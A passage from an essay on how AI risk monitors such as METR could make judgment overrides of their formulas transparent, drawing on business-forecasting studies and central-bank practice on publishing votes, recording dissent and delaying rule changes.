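A monitor can start by publishing both the formula's result and its own judgment in every report, even when they agree. Readers can then see how far and in which direction the monitor has moved the number. Over several reports, they can also see whether its adjustments always favour the same conclusion, which would reveal a bias like the 0.4 in the example. METR came close to publishing both in November, when it gave an overall judgment alongside its main estimate. The recession-dating committee, by contrast, uses no fixed weights, so there is no formula result to compare with its verdict.

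Business forecasting provides good evidence about such adjustments. In a 2009 study, Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where staff routinely adjusted the forecasts their software produced. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because staff made them when they knew something important that the software did not take into account. Small adjustments often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were also much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic about sales. This pattern would justify a penalty for overrides, with a larger penalty for those in the direction of the known bias. However, a monitor may not find out whether it was right as soon as sales forecasters do.

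Requiring a reason for each override is a simple way to discourage unnecessary ones. In a laboratory experiment that Goodwin published in 2000, people made fewer harmful changes to reliable statistical forecasts when they had to request a change explicitly and give a reason for it. A useful explanation would state what happened, why the formula cannot reflect it, how much difference it makes and what later evidence would show that the override was wrong. The monitor should then review the override on a fixed date. A log of reasons and outcomes would have helped the Bank of England's staff learn from the many adjustments that Bernanke criticised. If the surprise cannot wait for the next scheduled report, the monitor should include the same explanation in the off-cycle release.

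Frequent overrides can also show that a monitor's formula is bad or that the monitor overrides it too readily. If unforeseen shifts affect 10% of reports, independently of one another, a monitor has less than a 1% chance of needing three overrides in four reports. If it makes three anyway, its audience should ask for a new formula.

Recording dissent lets readers see how much a judgment depends on who made it. Suppose ten assessors put the acceleration at 2 on average. They might all have chosen figures between 1.8 and 2.2, or half might have said 1.2 and half 2.8. A government that would act on a 20% chance of a factor above 2.5 should do nothing in the first case and act in the second, but a report that gave only the average would look the same in both cases. Kwa mentions the disagreement within METR at the top of the note, but does not say who disagreed or what figure they would have preferred.

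Mihov and Sibert's model gives another reason to publish votes. Its committee has two members with overlapping terms. Each is either a hawk, who always votes for zero inflation, or a dove, who would like to create surprise inflation. Doves have a reason to vote like hawks early in their terms, because the public will then expect less inflation later. They find this worthwhile when shocks are small but not when they are large. The committee therefore tends to keep inflation low in normal times and respond in emergencies, much as in Lohmann's model, without anyone having to define an emergency. Under a wide range of assumptions, it does better than either a zero-inflation rule or a single opportunistic policymaker. The result requires the public to see how each member voted, since otherwise doves could not build individual reputations.

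A panel of AI assessors with staggered terms might work similarly. Members who want to sound alarms might hold back over minor findings so that people will believe them about major ones. But a central banker's reputation in the model depends only on past votes, whereas an assessor's should also depend on being right.

Evidence from central banks supports publishing votes but gives some reason for caution about publishing discussions. Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in 2004 that the Bank of England's voting record helped predict later changes in interest rates, so dissenting votes contained information that the majority decision did not. But Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members of the Fed's rate-setting committee became less willing to voice disagreement in meetings once they knew the Fed would publish full transcripts. A monitor could promptly publish each assessor's estimate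 with a short explanation, and keep the record of the discussion private for some years.

All of these procedures fail if a monitor can change the rule instead of overriding it, because a change that applies to the current report has the same effect as an override without the consequences. For a similar reason, Kydland and Prescott suggested that legislated rules for monetary and fiscal policy should take effect only after two years, with faster changes only in emergencies. They also wanted the rules to be simple, so that anyone could see when a policymaker broke them. The delay works because nobody knows which conclusion a new rule will favour when it takes effect.

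The Bank of England did something similar in February 2014. According to its *Minutes of the Monetary Policy Committee Meeting* (2014), the new guidance would apply only once unemployment had reached the existing threshold, so the old promise stayed in force until then. Anthropic's July revision of its acceleration threshold, by contrast, applied to the next risk report.

A two-year delay would be too long for AI, but one reporting cycle would be enough to stop a monitor from choosing the rule for a report after seeing that report's evidence, as long as it had not yet seen the evidence for the next one. If the old rule has clearly stopped working in the meantime, the monitor can publish the old rule's result, explain why it is overriding that result, and apply the new rule from the next report.
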